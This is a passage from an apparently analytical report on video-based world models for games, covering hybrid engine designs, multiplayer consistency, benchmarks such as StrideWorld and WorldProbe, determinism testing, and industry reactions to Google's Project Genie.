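*Programmable World Model* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single picture and a description. A detector finds the visible objects and estimates their boxes. The coding agent then writes the rules, such as which characters are enemies and how much damage a shot does. Boxes make this much easier because the code only has to tip over a box to knock a character down, and the video model draws the limbs moving. A conventional game would need a jointed model and an animation.

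The system was tested in 50 short combat scenes, with a vision-language model as the judge. The number of living characters on screen matched the engine's count in 94 per cent of 400 sampled frames. Two world models without a separate state, which received the same events as text prompts, scored 41 and 32 per cent. When a character died in the engine, the video showed a death 98 per cent of the time, compared with 8 and 58 per cent for the other two models.

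The test of deaths was lenient, because it was passed if any of three frames showed a dead character, even the wrong one. The count is a more informative measure, and it was wrong in about one frame in 17, although some of those errors may be the judge's.

In the strict design, the engine has no record of objects that the video model invents. If the camera turns and the model draws an apple on a table, the player can't pick it up. *ONEIRA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by adding such objects to the state. Oneira generates video in ten-second segments. After each one, the system can search the frames for new objects, estimate a box for each and enter them in its state table, so the next action can involve the apple. If somebody moves the apple, the engine marks it as absent from its old place and registers it again when it comes to rest in view.

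Taking state from generated pixels breaks a rule in *Zing-1.0*. It lets the world grow as the player explores, but an object that the model draws by mistake can also become part of the state.

The table also helps with out-of-date memories. In the earlier example, a player demolished a tower and old frames brought it back. Oneira retrieves old frames too, but only those in which the objects' conditions match the table, so it should reject a frame of the standing tower if the table records that the tower is gone.

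Yang and colleagues compared Oneira with four other video models in 100 test cases. The requested change happened in 78 per cent of Oneira's videos, compared with 49 per cent for the best of the others. The right object changed in 82 per cent, compared with 53 per cent. When the researchers retrained the model without the boxes in the guide, this second figure fell to 61 per cent. The boxes therefore help a great deal in picking out, say, the middle one of three identical cups.

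In 50 further cases, the camera turned away from a changed object and came back. The object still looked changed in 80 per cent of them, compared with 68 per cent for Oneira's underlying video model, which had the same number of memory frames but no table. Oneira's failures show the limits of stored state. The engine records each outcome before the model draws it, so when the drawing is wrong, the table contains a change that the player can't see.

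Oneira is also not designed for fast play. Drawing the boxes for a ten-second clip takes about nine seconds, and the model generates the video only after that. The training data also cover only 12 kinds of action.

### Several players in one world

If several players share a world, their views have to agree with one another as well as with the past. One option for a pure video model is to generate all the views jointly. For two players, this means drawing both pictures from a single distribution:

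*p*(*o*¹, *o*² | *H*¹, *H*², *a*¹, *a*²)

The superscripts identify the players. Suppose both players approach an unseen door in the same corridor, and the odds are again 70 to 30 that it is oak rather than steel. If the program drew each view independently, the players would see the same material only 58 per cent of the time. When the network generates the views jointly, it can use each view while drawing the other and make the doors match.

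The shared context can also work as a limited memory. While one player keeps looking at the door, recent frames of it are still available when the other player looks back. Once both have looked away for longer than the context window, the door can change for both.

The other option is for all players to share one engine state, as in an ordinary online shooter. The lock, the score and each player's position then have one authoritative value each. Huang and colleagues describe an intermediate design, MASS, which has an explicit shared state but updates it with a learned network. All players would receive the same state, but the network's mistakes could build up in it.

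Players who share a world state can still see different pictures, because each player's video model starts from its own noise. One player may see an oak door where another sees steel, unless the caption or a shared reference picture specifies the material. This becomes a problem when one player tells the other to meet at the steel door. Zhang and colleagues list consistent views across players as future work for Matrix-Game. They also mention Mora, which already combines a coding agent, 3D generation and a video model to build multiplayer games. PixVerse acknowledges that it has yet to demonstrate competitive multiplayer games on its own engine.

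Each player also needs a separate stream of generated video. Matrix-Game 4.0 would need roughly one powerful graphics card per player, while the shared engine would need very little computing power.

### Where the picture and the state can disagree

Luo and colleagues warn that the video model can draw a door where the engine has a wall. If the player walks towards it, the engine stops them at what looks like an opening. The mistake doesn't damage the world state, but the player can't tell whether the picture or the engine is wrong. The door also becomes part of the recent frames the model works from, so the model may keep drawing it.

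Some mismatches are deliberate. During a session, *Zing-1.0* lets players type events that change the picture but not the engine's state. This is fine for a sunset, but characters could not stand on a bridge added this way.

Delay causes another mismatch, because the picture shows an earlier state than the engine's current one. A monster running at five metres per second covers 56 centimetres in 112 milliseconds, but nearly eight metres in Magpie's 1.55 seconds. A player who aims at the monster in the picture would miss by that distance unless the game corrected for the delay.

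Textures and other small details can differ between runs, and sometimes between visits. Fan and colleagues note that the geometry does not keep the invented appearance of a place the same when the player returns. Captions, reference pictures and earlier frames all help keep it consistent. Zing-1.0 accepts separate reference pictures for the scene and each character, and uses them throughout play. The exact wood grain would still depend on the noise and, as with any video model, on the hardware. This matters little for decoration, but if the colour of a door is a clue in a puzzle, the designer should store it in the state and check that the model draws it correctly.

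A coding agent can write rules that are wrong. It might, for example, write a rule that uses up the key even if the player tries it on the wrong door, which would make the game impossible to finish. The engine would apply this rule every time, but a tester could correct it far more easily than a rule that exists only in a network's weights.

Developers already automate some of this testing. Fan and colleagues describe EdenLive, which runs each agent-written game with real inputs, checks the resulting state and makes a limited number of repairs. In Zing-1.0's test, a coding agent built a small collection course, fixed two automatically reported errors, and replayed inputs that reached all eight targets. Such tests can show that a game runs and its goals are reachable, but they can't easily show that its rules are the ones the player wanted. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their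 agent gets rules right.

Matrix-Game 4.0 also needs a separate video model for each game. The coding agent can turn a race into a chase because both take place in the same city, but moving the game to a space station would probably require new recordings and more training. Zing-1.0, a system of the same kind, avoids this limit because it takes each world's appearance from text and reference pictures, so one model can draw many different worlds.

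### Is it just a conventional game with a new renderer?

This objection seems right about reliability. The conventional code provides the persistence and rule fidelity. The video model adds nothing to them, and its mistakes can make a correct state look wrong. The objection applies especially well to Matrix-Game 4.0, whose model learned from scenes that already existed in full detail in Unreal Engine and so did not reduce the artwork needed for them.

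The developers mainly argue that their systems make games easier to create and change. In its own ratings, which are not test results, the Zing team scores its design equal to a conventional big-budget engine on rules and precise movement, and better at changing the appearance quickly and responding to events that players type in.

In one of Zing-1.0's examples, a coding agent built a race between two combine harvesters that score only for wheat neither has cut before. The engine recorded every square metre cut, and the player won 291 to 187. The asset library contained no harvester, so the agent assembled one from simple shapes and left its final appearance to the video model. In a conventional engine, somebody would have had to model and texture the harvester to get a finished look.

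Part of the advantage has little to do with video models, though. Coding agents can also write rules for conventional games, and *Zing-1.0* cites AutoUE, which generates and tests gameplay code in Unreal Engine. The video model replaces the detailed artwork and animation. This saves work during development, but PixVerse says that each session on its engine needs more computing than conventional rendering of the same visual quality.

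The objection is weaker against Oneira, which can invent an apple that the player can then pick up. No conventional renderer does that. But Oneira failed to show the requested change in about a fifth of its tests, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a locked door in an ordinary game.

To make the trade-off easier to judge, Luo and colleagues propose running the same inputs through a plain proxy, a conventional render with finished artwork and a neural render. Researchers could then compare the delay, how well the visible objects and events match the engine, and how many control errors players make. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet.

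## How consistent are current systems when they are tested?

A tester can check a conventional game against its own variables. If the game stores a wall as three metres away, a picture that shows it at four metres is wrong. A pure video model has no such record, and many different rooms would be acceptable behind an unopened door. Testers therefore need to compare the video with something else, such as the starting picture, a recording of a real game, or the video's own earlier frames. They can also use simple facts about movement, for example that a step forwards and a step back should cancel out.

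### How a measurement can hide the error

Many benchmarks compare a video with a reference built from that same video. To check a scene's geometry, a program builds a 3D model from the generated frames and measures how well the frames agree with it. If a wall slowly bulges, the program may build a 3D model that includes the bulge and so miss most of the error.

*StrideWorld*, a benchmark from November 2026, tested one such measure, based on the reconstruction network VGGT. The measure distinguished generated videos from renderings of a rigid scene for only three of 15 world models. It was also more sensitive to heavy blur and compression than to the strongest deformation in the trial.

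Tests of movement have a similar problem. World models share no unit of distance, and one key press can move the camera 80 times as far in one model as in another. Many benchmarks therefore stretch or shrink the expected path until it fits the generated one. With expected positions *p*ᵢ and observed positions *q*ᵢ along a line, the best scale is

*s* = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ²

Suppose four key presses should take the player to 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, but the pace doubles halfway and the player reaches 1, 2, 4 and 6 metres. The player ends two metres too far. Scaling the expected positions by the best factor, 41/30 or about 1.37, moves the expected end to 5.47 metres and reduces the error there to 0.53 metres.

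In a trial with rendered videos whose pace increased by half, a test with a fitted scale flagged 43 per cent, while a test with a fixed reference flagged 94 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Other recent benchmarks may also miss such changes. According to *StrideWorld*, WorldRoamBench builds its reference path from the distances in the generated video, and WorldExam normalises the distance moved when it checks key presses and text commands.

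### Fixed points in the starting picture

*StrideWorld* fixes its reference before the camera moves. It uses 140 starting pictures from 30 scenes, 24 of them built in Unreal Engine 5 and six of them real places measured with a laser scanner, so the true distance of points in each picture is known. A program picks several hundred points and splits them into two halves. It follows all of them through the generated video and calculates the camera's position from the first half. It then predicts where the second half, *Q*, should appear if the scene has kept its shape. The error in frame *t* is

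*e*ₜ = (1/|*Q*|) · Σ *φ*ᵢ,ₜ

where *φ*ᵢ,ₜ is the angle between the predicted and the observed direction of point *i*. Since the camera's position comes from the video, a model that turns too far loses nothing here.

Following points through a video is imprecise, so the researchers measured the same errors in renderings of the true scenes, made along the same camera paths and with each model's resolution and compression. All 15 models had larger errors than these renderings, from 1.6 times as large for Lyra 2.0 to 7.3 times for HY-World 1.5. A scene that kept its shape would also fail this test if its depth were wrong. When the researchers allowed for wrong depths, Lyra 2.0, which draws from stored 3D points, no longer had larger errors than the renderings. The other 14 models still had errors at least 1.2 times as large as the renderings' errors, so they deformed their scenes.

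The deformations were small, with median errors ranging from 0.11 to 0.40 degrees. At a distance of five metres, 0.4 degrees is about 3.5 centimetres, and some of the measured error is tracking noise. The videos were also short. The longest sequences lasted between two and 16 seconds, depending on the model. The test can therefore detect small movements in a wall while the player walks past, but it can't show whether the wall is still there when the player comes back.

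People can see the larger differences. Ten raters compared pairs of videos in which one video's error was at least twice the other's. In all 39 pairs without a tie, the majority chose the video with the smaller error as more stable.

### Do key presses add up?

*StrideWorld* also tests whether six commands, for moving in four directions and turning left or right, keep the same effect. From every starting picture, each model held each command for 16 steps under three seeds and then followed eight mixed routes. This produced 3,640 videos per model and 54,600 in total.

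The program measures the camera movement of one command, called its stride, from the first four steps of each held command. It can then predict where a route should end by chaining the strides:

*H* = *U*₁ · *U*₂ · … · *U*ₙ

Each *U* is the movement and turn of one step, and *H* is the predicted final position and direction. If a model moves 20 centimetres per forward step and 15 per step to the right, two steps forward and one to the right should end 40 centimetres ahead and 15 to the right. Each model is judged only against its own steps, so their length doesn't matter.

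When a single command was held, 12 of the 14 models with measurable strides ended within 0.8 to 1.25 times the predicted distance or turn. Routes that mixed commands were much harder, as the results for these six models show.

| Model | Movement after 16 held steps, relative to prediction | Routes with a stalled step | Routes ending within one stride of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-World 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.3% | 84.3% |
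| Lyra 2.0 | 1.01 | 1.0% | 75.9% |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.7% | 42.5% |
| SANA-WM | 1.09 | 36.5% | 7.2% |
| HY-World 1.5 | 0.97 | 54.0% | 3.8% |
| DreamX-World | 2.11 | 12.3% | 0.5% |

A step counts as stalled if the camera covers less than a tenth of its usual stride. Stalls happened most often when the command changed. In 86 per cent of switches between perpendicular directions, DreamX-World's camera instead kept moving at least half a stride in the old direction. The two top-ranked models both scale movement by the estimated depth of the scene, which seems to help, though two models are too few to prove it. The models' rankings for scene rigidity were unrelated to their rankings for following combined commands.

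Part of this problem is easy to reduce. The researchers rendered 112 short clips in which every command moves the camera by an exact amount, and used them to fine-tune the slower base versions of two models. The share of routes with a stall fell from 72.0 to 11.2 per cent for HY-World 1.5 and from 57.9 to 23.1 per cent for SANA-WM. The improvement carried over to real photographs, although all the clips showed synthetic interiors.

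When the researchers varied the step lengths in the HY-World 1.5 clips at random, about four fifths of the reduction in stalls remained. The model had apparently learned mainly that every command should move the camera. Accuracy improved less, and only 11.4 per cent of routes for HY-World 1.5 and 24.1 per cent for SANA-WM ended within one stride of the predicted position. The base version of SANA-WM needs 60 denoising steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain would remain after converting the model into one fast enough to play.

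### Opposite moves and no move at all

Algebra offers another reference that doesn't depend on the video. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Group Actions*, test three rules that movement should obey. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the player's position and direction after starting at *s* and making the move *a*, then

*f*(*s*, 0) = *s*

*f*(*f*(*s*, *a*), −*a*) = *s*

*f*(*f*(*s*, *a*), *b*) = *f*(*s*, *a* followed by *b*)

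An empty command should change nothing, a move and its opposite should cancel, and dividing a movement differently between steps should not change where it ends. Walking forwards and then turning leads to a different place from turning and then walking, so the researchers applied the last rule only to short movements with small turns.

They tested NWM, a model trained on video from mobile robots, and a version of DIAMOND, the early game model, adapted to the same kind of footage. A program estimated the camera's position from the generated video. The error measure combines distance and rotation, so it has no simple unit. For NWM, the error was 2.10 after empty commands, which should leave the camera still. That was almost as high as the 2.29 after a move and its opposite, which should return the camera to where it started. The error was 0.79 for the different divisions of a movement. Training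 on the three rules lowered the average error modestly, from 1.73 to 1.50.

*StrideWorld* found that opposite commands often have different strides in newer models too. Given these strides, 56 to 94 per cent of the route pairs designed to test cancellation should have shown a reliable mismatch in 14 of its 15 models. But for 13 models, exact cancellation fitted the actual routes better than these predictions did. Forward and backward steps may therefore differ when a player holds each key separately, yet cancel fairly well in a short detour.

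### Returning to a recorded place

A recording from a real game shows what a place should look like when the player returns. *LoopNav* (2025) uses about 250 hours of recorded movement in Minecraft. The model receives the recorded walk from A to B as context and is scored only on the walk back to A, which it must generate. In a harder version, the player walks from A to B to C and then returns to A by a new path. *WorldPack* calls the first task spatial memory and the second spatial reasoning, because the second requires the model to work out how the places fit together.

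*MIND* (2026) extends this kind of test beyond Minecraft, with 250 videos at 1080p and 24 frames per second, half in first person and half in third person. It compares frames from the outward trip with frames from the return trip. It also includes 50 videos with different sets of actions, to test whether a model adapts when the same command moves the player by a different amount.

Comparing generated images with a recording mixes up errors of memory with errors of control. If an image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers about 64 degrees, a model that stops a turn two degrees short shifts everything in view by about 40 pixels. The oak door may be correct and still count as an error, because its pixels don't line up with those in the recording. *WorldPack* adds human inspection to its scores for LoopNav, since no single measure captures whether a world stays consistent over a long time.

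LoopNav is also easier than real play because its context comes from the game and contains none of the model's own errors. SceneMemBench, the Unreal Engine test described earlier, also gave models context free of their own errors, but even the best model did not achieve a perfect match.

### Letting an agent explore

The benchmark *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) has an AI agent steer, because a route planned in advance may lead into a wall that the video model has just generated. After each chunk of video, a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, uses the recent frames to choose the next movement. Other programs track the target and estimate the distance to obstacles.

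In the 164 cases, the agent has to approach a partly hidden target, follow a road or corridor, look at a place from several sides, or explore one new area after another. Ten open models produced more than 1,600 rollouts, or about 800 minutes of video. Rollouts could last up to 180 seconds, but each model's average was between 40 and 60 seconds, and at most 27 per cent of any model's rollouts lasted over a minute.

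A vision-language model gave all the scores in the table, from 0 to 10. The content score covers single frames, including whether objects and their arrangement make sense. The memory score is based on comparing views of the same place at different times. The evolution score covers whether objects and scenes change plausibly over the whole rollout.

| Model | Content | Change in content per minute | Memory | Evolution |
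|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 6.09 | −3.7 | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| WorldPlay (HY) | 6.08 | −4.3 | 5.37 | 3.57 |
| WorldPlay (Wan) | 6.29 | −5.5 | 4.16 | 2.51 |
| LingBot-World | 6.61 | −1.6 | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 5.76 | −3.1 | 6.31 | 3.29 |
| SANA-WM | 6.91 | −3.2 | 5.62 | 4.06 |
| DreamX-World | 7.36 | −1.1 | 5.87 | 5.17 |
| AlayaWorld | 6.14 | −5.6 | 6.53 | 4.41 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 7.55 | −0.9 | 5.92 | 4.24 |
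| ABot-World | 6.39 | −3.9 | 5.20 | 3.90 |

Three image-quality programs also rated the pictures. On a common ten-point scale, content scores fell faster than picture-quality scores for nine of the ten models, so a frame can stay sharp while its content stops making sense.

The researchers conclude that newer models generally degrade more slowly, and LingBot-World v2 did lose less than its predecessor. But two models from July 2026 are clear exceptions. AlayaWorld lost content faster than any other model, and ABot-World lost picture quality fastest. The detailed quality figures rest on only the 327 rollouts with complete scores, about a fifth of the total.

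For the memory score, a program estimates the camera's path from the video and chooses up to five viewpoints at least three metres apart. Around each one, it collects frames taken at least eight seconds apart from nearly the same position, and the vision-language model compares them. Like the fitted references described above, the estimated path depends on the video being tested, so it may be wrong if the video model replaces a room with a different one.

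*WorldProbe* reports that when the camera looks away briefly and turns back, the scene usually remains recognisable, though details change. It reports much less consistency when the camera returns after a long absence or from a new direction. The model then often draws something incompatible with the earlier view, sometimes an entirely different scene. For example, a player who walks round the building and approaches the oak door from the other side may find no door. Earlier frames give the model little help in this case because they show other surfaces, or the same ones at a steep angle.

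The evidence for this difference is mainly a set of examples. The benchmark does not score the two kinds of return separately, and it compares only frames that face within 30 degrees of the chosen viewpoint, which excludes many approaches from a new side. The researchers also say that models tend to keep the layout and lose the texture, but all ten models scored higher overall on texture than on layout. A model that generated a new room in the same style would produce that pattern, since the stone walls would match but the doors would be in different places.

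Rollouts scored low on evolution when objects split, vanished, multiplied or moved along with the camera. DreamX-World scored highest, at 5.17, which is only about the middle of the scale.

These scores are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. *WorldProbe* reports no comparison between its vision-language model's ratings and human ones. When a rollout ends too early, it repeats the rollout up to three times and keeps the longest. It also screens out videos with severe faults before scoring. The share of videos that passed this screening ranged from 49 per cent for LingBot-World to 90 per cent for AlayaWorld, so screening probably inflates the weaker models' scores most.

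### Closed models and game rules

Both large benchmarks rank only open models, because testers can run these on their own computers and control every input, so the most advanced closed systems are missing. *StrideWorld* collected 672 videos from Genie 3 through its web page, but the page doesn't record exactly when each input takes effect, so the researchers could check only the direction of movement and couldn't measure strides. All 115 videos of straight movement with a measurable end point went the right way. Turns usually took the starting scene out of view, and only five of 96 turning videos were measurable. These results provide very little evidence about whether Genie 3 keeps a place the same, and none about Genie 4.

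The tests also focus far more on camera movement than on game rules. All the scenes in *StrideWorld* are static, and the agent in *WorldProbe* can only move the camera. The evolution score covers cause and effect, but none of these tests involves trying a locked door, spending ammunition or picking up a key. The 50 pairs of hidden facts in *State World Models* come closer to testing rules.

### Running the same inputs twice

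Two of these benchmarks compare repeated runs with identical inputs, but both change the random noise between runs and compare only the camera's movement.

*World Models as Group Actions* generates five videos from the same first frame and the same actions. It then averages the difference between the camera paths over all ten pairs of videos:

*E* = 2/(*N*(*N*−1)) · Σ *d*(path *i*, path *j*)

where *N* is the number of runs, *d* is the average distance between two paths over time, and the sum covers every pair once. For NWM, this difference grew from 0.65 over 16 frames to 1.52 over 64. Training on the algebraic rules reduced the second figure to 1.28.

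*StrideWorld* measured how much step length varied across three seeds from the same starting image. For movement in the four directions, the standard deviation was 2.5 per cent of the average step for HY-World 2.0, 46 per cent for HY-World 1.5 and 77 per cent for H3-World, which takes its commands as text. On mixed routes, random variation was still a smaller problem than missing the predicted end point. For the 13 models with enough completed routes, the typical distance from that point was 1.8 to 3.7 times the spread between seeds.

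Neither benchmark reports what happens when the seed is also kept the same. *StrideWorld* generated the seed-0 routes twice for four models but doesn't report whether the two sets of videos matched. The exact repeats described earlier, such as Li and Chen's with Matrix-Game 2.0, covered a few models in separate experiments.

A fuller test would start from a fixed script that assigns every input to a particular chunk. An agent like the one in WorldProbe reacts to what it sees, so if it played each run afresh, a small difference in the picture would soon lead to different inputs. A tester could instead let the agent play once, record its commands and replay them as the script for several comparisons.

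| Comparison | What changes between runs | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Nothing | Whether the system is deterministic |
| Busy server | The number of other sessions | Whether other players affect the result, for example through batching |
| Different hardware | The type of GPU | Whether a recorded run still works on another machine |
| New seed | The random noise | How much of the world is left to chance |

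For each run, the test would record the first frame that differs, the camera's path, and a list of facts such as which room lies behind a door and whether the door opened. It would record the facts separately because the camera's movement can repeat well when other things in the scene do not. Sundar and colleagues found this when they reran their driving model on a different GPU, and the model would have seemed repeatable if they had measured only the camera.

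A tester can also score facts simply, by the share of pairs of runs that agree. If a door opens in seven of ten runs and stays shut in three, there are 45 pairs of runs. The door opens in both runs in 21 pairs and stays shut in both in three, so the runs agree in 24 pairs, or 53 per cent. The tester would also have to note which result the rules require, because a door that wrongly opens every time would score 100 per cent.

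Ten runs would be too few to find rare differences. If a result changes in one run out of 100, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 10 per cent for ten runs and 95 per cent for 300. With a one-minute script, 300 runs would take five hours on a single machine that generates video in real time.

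## Which interactive content can tolerate this, and which cannot?

On 29 January 2026, Google opened Project Genie to adult subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in the United States. The web app let them create a world from text or a picture and explore it for 60 seconds. Google warned that the worlds might not follow the prompt or real-world physics, and that characters could respond late. Investors still sold shares in game companies. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares*, Take-Two, the publisher of Grand Theft Auto, closed 7.9 per cent lower the next day. The game platform Roblox fell about 13.2 per cent, and Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, fell 24.2 per cent. In *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model*, Kachwala (2026) described the product as a possible threat to the way studios had made games for over a decade.

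Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, responded in a public statement, which Video Games Chronicle quotes at length in *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie AI*.

### Bromberg's argument and his interest

Bromberg agrees that world models can generate high-quality interactive video from very little input. But creators' main way to edit the result is to change the prompt, which isn't deterministic or precise enough for finished game mechanics. As a result, he writes, the outputs remain "probabilistic and non-deterministic", and "unsuitable on their own for games that require consistent, repeatable player experiences".

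The inference from prompting to non-determinism is weak, because prompting limits a creator's control, while variation between runs comes from random noise and the way computers process it. A fixed seed could produce the same world twice even if the creator could edit nothing, and a creator with complete control could still design a game full of dice rolls.

Bromberg proposes using generated worlds as raw material. He says that Unity's AI agents already turn ordinary video into game scenes, and that video with a movable camera would give them more to work with. Developers would then add physics, game logic and networking in Unity, so the game behaves the same on every device and in every session. This would solve the reliability problem much as the fixed 3D worlds described earlier do, with the same drawback that the scene, once it is an ordinary engine project, no longer generates anything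 new in response to the player.

The proposal also puts Unity's product at the centre. Writing to calm shareholders, Bromberg said that Unity remains the "system of record" and that Google's technology broadens its "addressable market", according to mobilegamer.biz's *Unity boss Bromberg moves to calm markets*. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026) reports that he called world models and engines "complementary, not duplicative" on an earnings call on 11 February. He also announced a test version of Unity's own AI tools that would let developers create complete casual games from prompts alone.

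Still, people with the opposite interest said similar things. Alexandre Moufarek of Google DeepMind told a developers' conference that Genie 3 was "not at all at a stage" where his team could simply make a game with it, according to TechSpot. Jonathan Lai, a partner at the investment firm a16z, argued that world models suit traditional games poorly because neither the player nor the developer knows exactly what will happen until it does. Players of ordinary games often don't know either, but the game's rules limit what can happen.

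### The case for a game that generates itself

*Position*, the 2025 paper in favour of generative game engines, argues that players eventually exhaust content that developers made in advance, even in a game as large as *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*. Conventional games also cannot adapt their content to each player, and they take large teams a long time to make. A generated game could keep producing new places and events, and someone without technical skills could create one by describing it. The paper says that merely imitating existing games has limited value.

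The paper ranks engines from level 0, where people make everything by hand, to level 4, where a world develops its own societies. GameNGen and Oasis are at level 2, which covers immediate responses to the player's actions. At level 3, a player might assassinate a faction leader in the first act and cause riots in the third. By this ranking, the models of the time could not yet support a long story with consequences.

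*Position* also responds to the objection that generated content tends to be repetitive and full of bugs that are hard to fix. It argues that a model trained on vast amounts of data learns the rules of a world implicitly, which avoids the need for debugging. This is the least convincing part of the paper. GameNGen implicitly learned that firing a gun can make an enemy appear, and a developer could not correct that by changing a line of code.

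The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because *Position* puts scores, health and goals in a separate module for the rules of play. Tim Sweeney also expects engines and world models to merge, though his company, Epic, makes the Unreal Engine, so he has an interest similar to Bromberg's. He adds that a world model's memory is in an "inefficient and expensive format". For example, an engine can store whether the door is locked in a single bit, while one latent frame in Matrix-Game 4.0 takes up about 149 megabytes.

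Surprise is another argument for generated worlds. Players of Oasis looked at the sky on purpose to see where they would end up, so for them the model's loss of memory was the point of playing. Naavik, a games consultancy, thinks world models might eventually produce experiences that find an audience as a new medium, distributed more like videos than games. But surprise usually requires only that a new corridor be unpredictable the first time a player sees it. A conventional level generator can make such a corridor and then keep it unchanged.

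It's also unclear how long surprise keeps an audience interested. Naavik notes that tools such as Astrocade and Bitmagic already generate games with working rules and progression from a prompt, but that none of the hundreds of games produced has become a hit. Those tools are not world models, so this suggests that reliable rules don't guarantee an audience either.

### What game creators asked for

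In *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (2025), Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 27 game creators, in groups of three or four from the same studio, to learn what they would need. Each group tried a design probe, a set of invented but concrete AI features meant to start a discussion. The researchers then searched the transcripts for recurring themes.

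Two themes mattered for the design of models. Creators wanted many different ideas, but only ideas that fitted the physics, style and story of their game. They also wanted to work by small corrections, often without knowing in advance what they were looking for. One studio's chief operating officer described noticing that something was off and adjusting it, thousands of times over. From these themes, the researchers derived three requirements:

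- consistency, which covers both stable pictures and obedience to the game's mechanics, so it includes part of what this report calls rule fidelity;
- diversity, meaning that the model offers several different continuations of the same scene;
- persistency, meaning that a creator's change to the picture stays in the video that follows.

The researchers then built a model called WHAM and tested it against these requirements. They trained it on about 500,000 sessions, or more than seven years of play, of *Bleeding Edge*, a combat game for two teams of four. To test consistency, they gave the model one second of real play and the player's recorded inputs for the next ten seconds, then compared the statistics of its video with those of the real game. Larger models did better, and the largest could produce coherent sequences of up to two minutes. To test diversity, they compared the controller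 actions the model generated with those of human players. The two distributions were almost as close to each other as two random samples of human actions are.

The most direct test was of persistency. The researchers pasted a power cell, a character or a jump pad into eight places in the game and generated ten one-second videos from each. The objects lasted through 45 to 58 per cent of the videos when the researchers edited one frame, and 85 to 98 per cent when they edited five. This was an easy test, because five frames fill half of the model's one-second context window and the player stood still throughout. An object that passes it could still vanish when the player turns away.

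The three requirements don't include determinism. The creators wanted different results from the same starting point, and the prototype tool let them return to an earlier frame and branch off again, which only requires saving that frame. However, the interviews were about early ideas for games, so they don't show what the same people would accept in a finished product.

### Eight uses compared

In the table, "essential" means the use fails without the property, "helpful" means it works less well without it, and "optional" means most users would not miss it. These ratings are judgements, and the reasons follow.

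| Use | Determinism | Consistency | Persistence | Rule fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive play | Helpful; essential with rollback | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Other multiplayer | Optional; essential with lockstep | Essential, also between players | Essential | Essential |
| Puzzles and quests | Optional | Essential for clues | Essential | Essential |
| Long role-playing games | Optional | Essential | Essential, also between sessions | Essential |
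| Free exploration | Optional | Helpful | Optional | Optional |
| Prototyping | Helpful | Essential during a test | Essential for the designer's edits | Essential only for testing a rule |
| Film previsualisation | Optional | Essential within a shot | Helpful between shots | Optional |
| Training AI agents | Helpful | Essential | Essential for long tasks | Essential |

### Competition and shared worlds

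In a ranked match, any of these failures can make a player lose unfairly. A player may take cover behind a solid wall, then find a gap in it when the camera turns back. A hit may stop counting because the frames that showed it have left the context window. The same shot may kill one opponent but only wound another with the same health. Naavik notes that people put time into learning enemy patterns and climbing rankings because actions have predictable outcomes.

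A multiplayer game's need for determinism depends on how it synchronizes the players' machines. If one server generates every player's view, no other computer has to match it. Rollback, which many fighting games use, requires each computer to recalculate the last few moments and arrive at the same state. Rollback with a video model would require matching hardware and a fixed seed, and it would probably be too slow. Mortal Kombat XL can redo eight frames, or 133 milliseconds of play at 60 frames per second, in 16 milliseconds. Each of MIRA's latent frames covers 100 milliseconds of play and takes about 70 milliseconds to generate, so redoing the same stretch would require two latent frames and take about 140 milliseconds.

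Cooperative worlds have less at stake but need the same kind of agreement. If one player hands another a sword, exactly one of them should have it afterwards. If they build a house together, it should have the same rooms for both players and still be there the next day. *Position* itself says that inconsistent buildings would severely affect games like Minecraft. Determinism is essential only if the game uses lockstep, where each computer runs the whole world separately. Genie 3 was far from supporting cooperative games at launch. R&D World reports that the limitations Google listed included a small set of actions and rudimentary physics between several characters.

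### Puzzles and long stories

Random failures are especially damaging in puzzles because players learn from what doesn't work. If the right key fails one time in five, a player who tries it once may reasonably decide it is the wrong key and search elsewhere for an hour. Clues must also stay the same. If a mural shows the order in which to pull four levers and the model later redraws it with a different order, the puzzle can become impossible. The puzzle doesn't need determinism, though, because two players can have different murals as long as each mural matches its levers.

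Quests make the problem worse because one failed step can block all the later ones. In tests of Oneira, which combines a table of objects with a video model, the requested change appeared in 78 per cent of videos. If a quest needs five such changes and they succeed independently, the player would see all five in about 29 per cent of attempts (0.78⁵).

Long role-playing games must also stay consistent over many hours. A 40-hour game would fill 2,400 of the 60-second sessions that Project Genie offered at launch, and each session would have to start from everything the earlier ones had established. An assassinated leader must still be dead in the third act, and an innkeeper needs the same face on every visit so that the player can easily recognise them. Players who have spent hours making a character stronger expect its next blow to do more damage. A second playthrough can go differently, though,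 because dice rolls are a normal part of the genre.

### Exploring, sketching and filming

Generative video models are best suited to walking simulators, although Piotr Poniatowski, an analyst at mBank, meant the term as a criticism when he called Project Genie a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator". Someone strolling through an imaginary city has no score to lose and no locked door to remember. *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds* notes that running the same prompt again gives a slightly different result, and presents this as a way to keep going after the 60 seconds. Consistency still helps, because a tower that changes while out of view can spoil the illusion.

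Real places are more demanding because users may know what they should look like. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, users kept asking Genie for New York or their home towns, and Google responded by letting them start from Street View pictures. The model could draw the wrong street and still keep it stable, an error that none of the four properties covers.

According to Google DeepMind, game developers who tested Genie 4 used it to turn first ideas into explorable prototypes before writing engine code. They tried out visual styles, materials and ways of interacting. A minute of consistency may be enough for judging the look of a place, if the designer's edits stay. A fixed seed helps with comparisons, because if the noise changes along with the lighting, it's hard to tell which change improved the scene.

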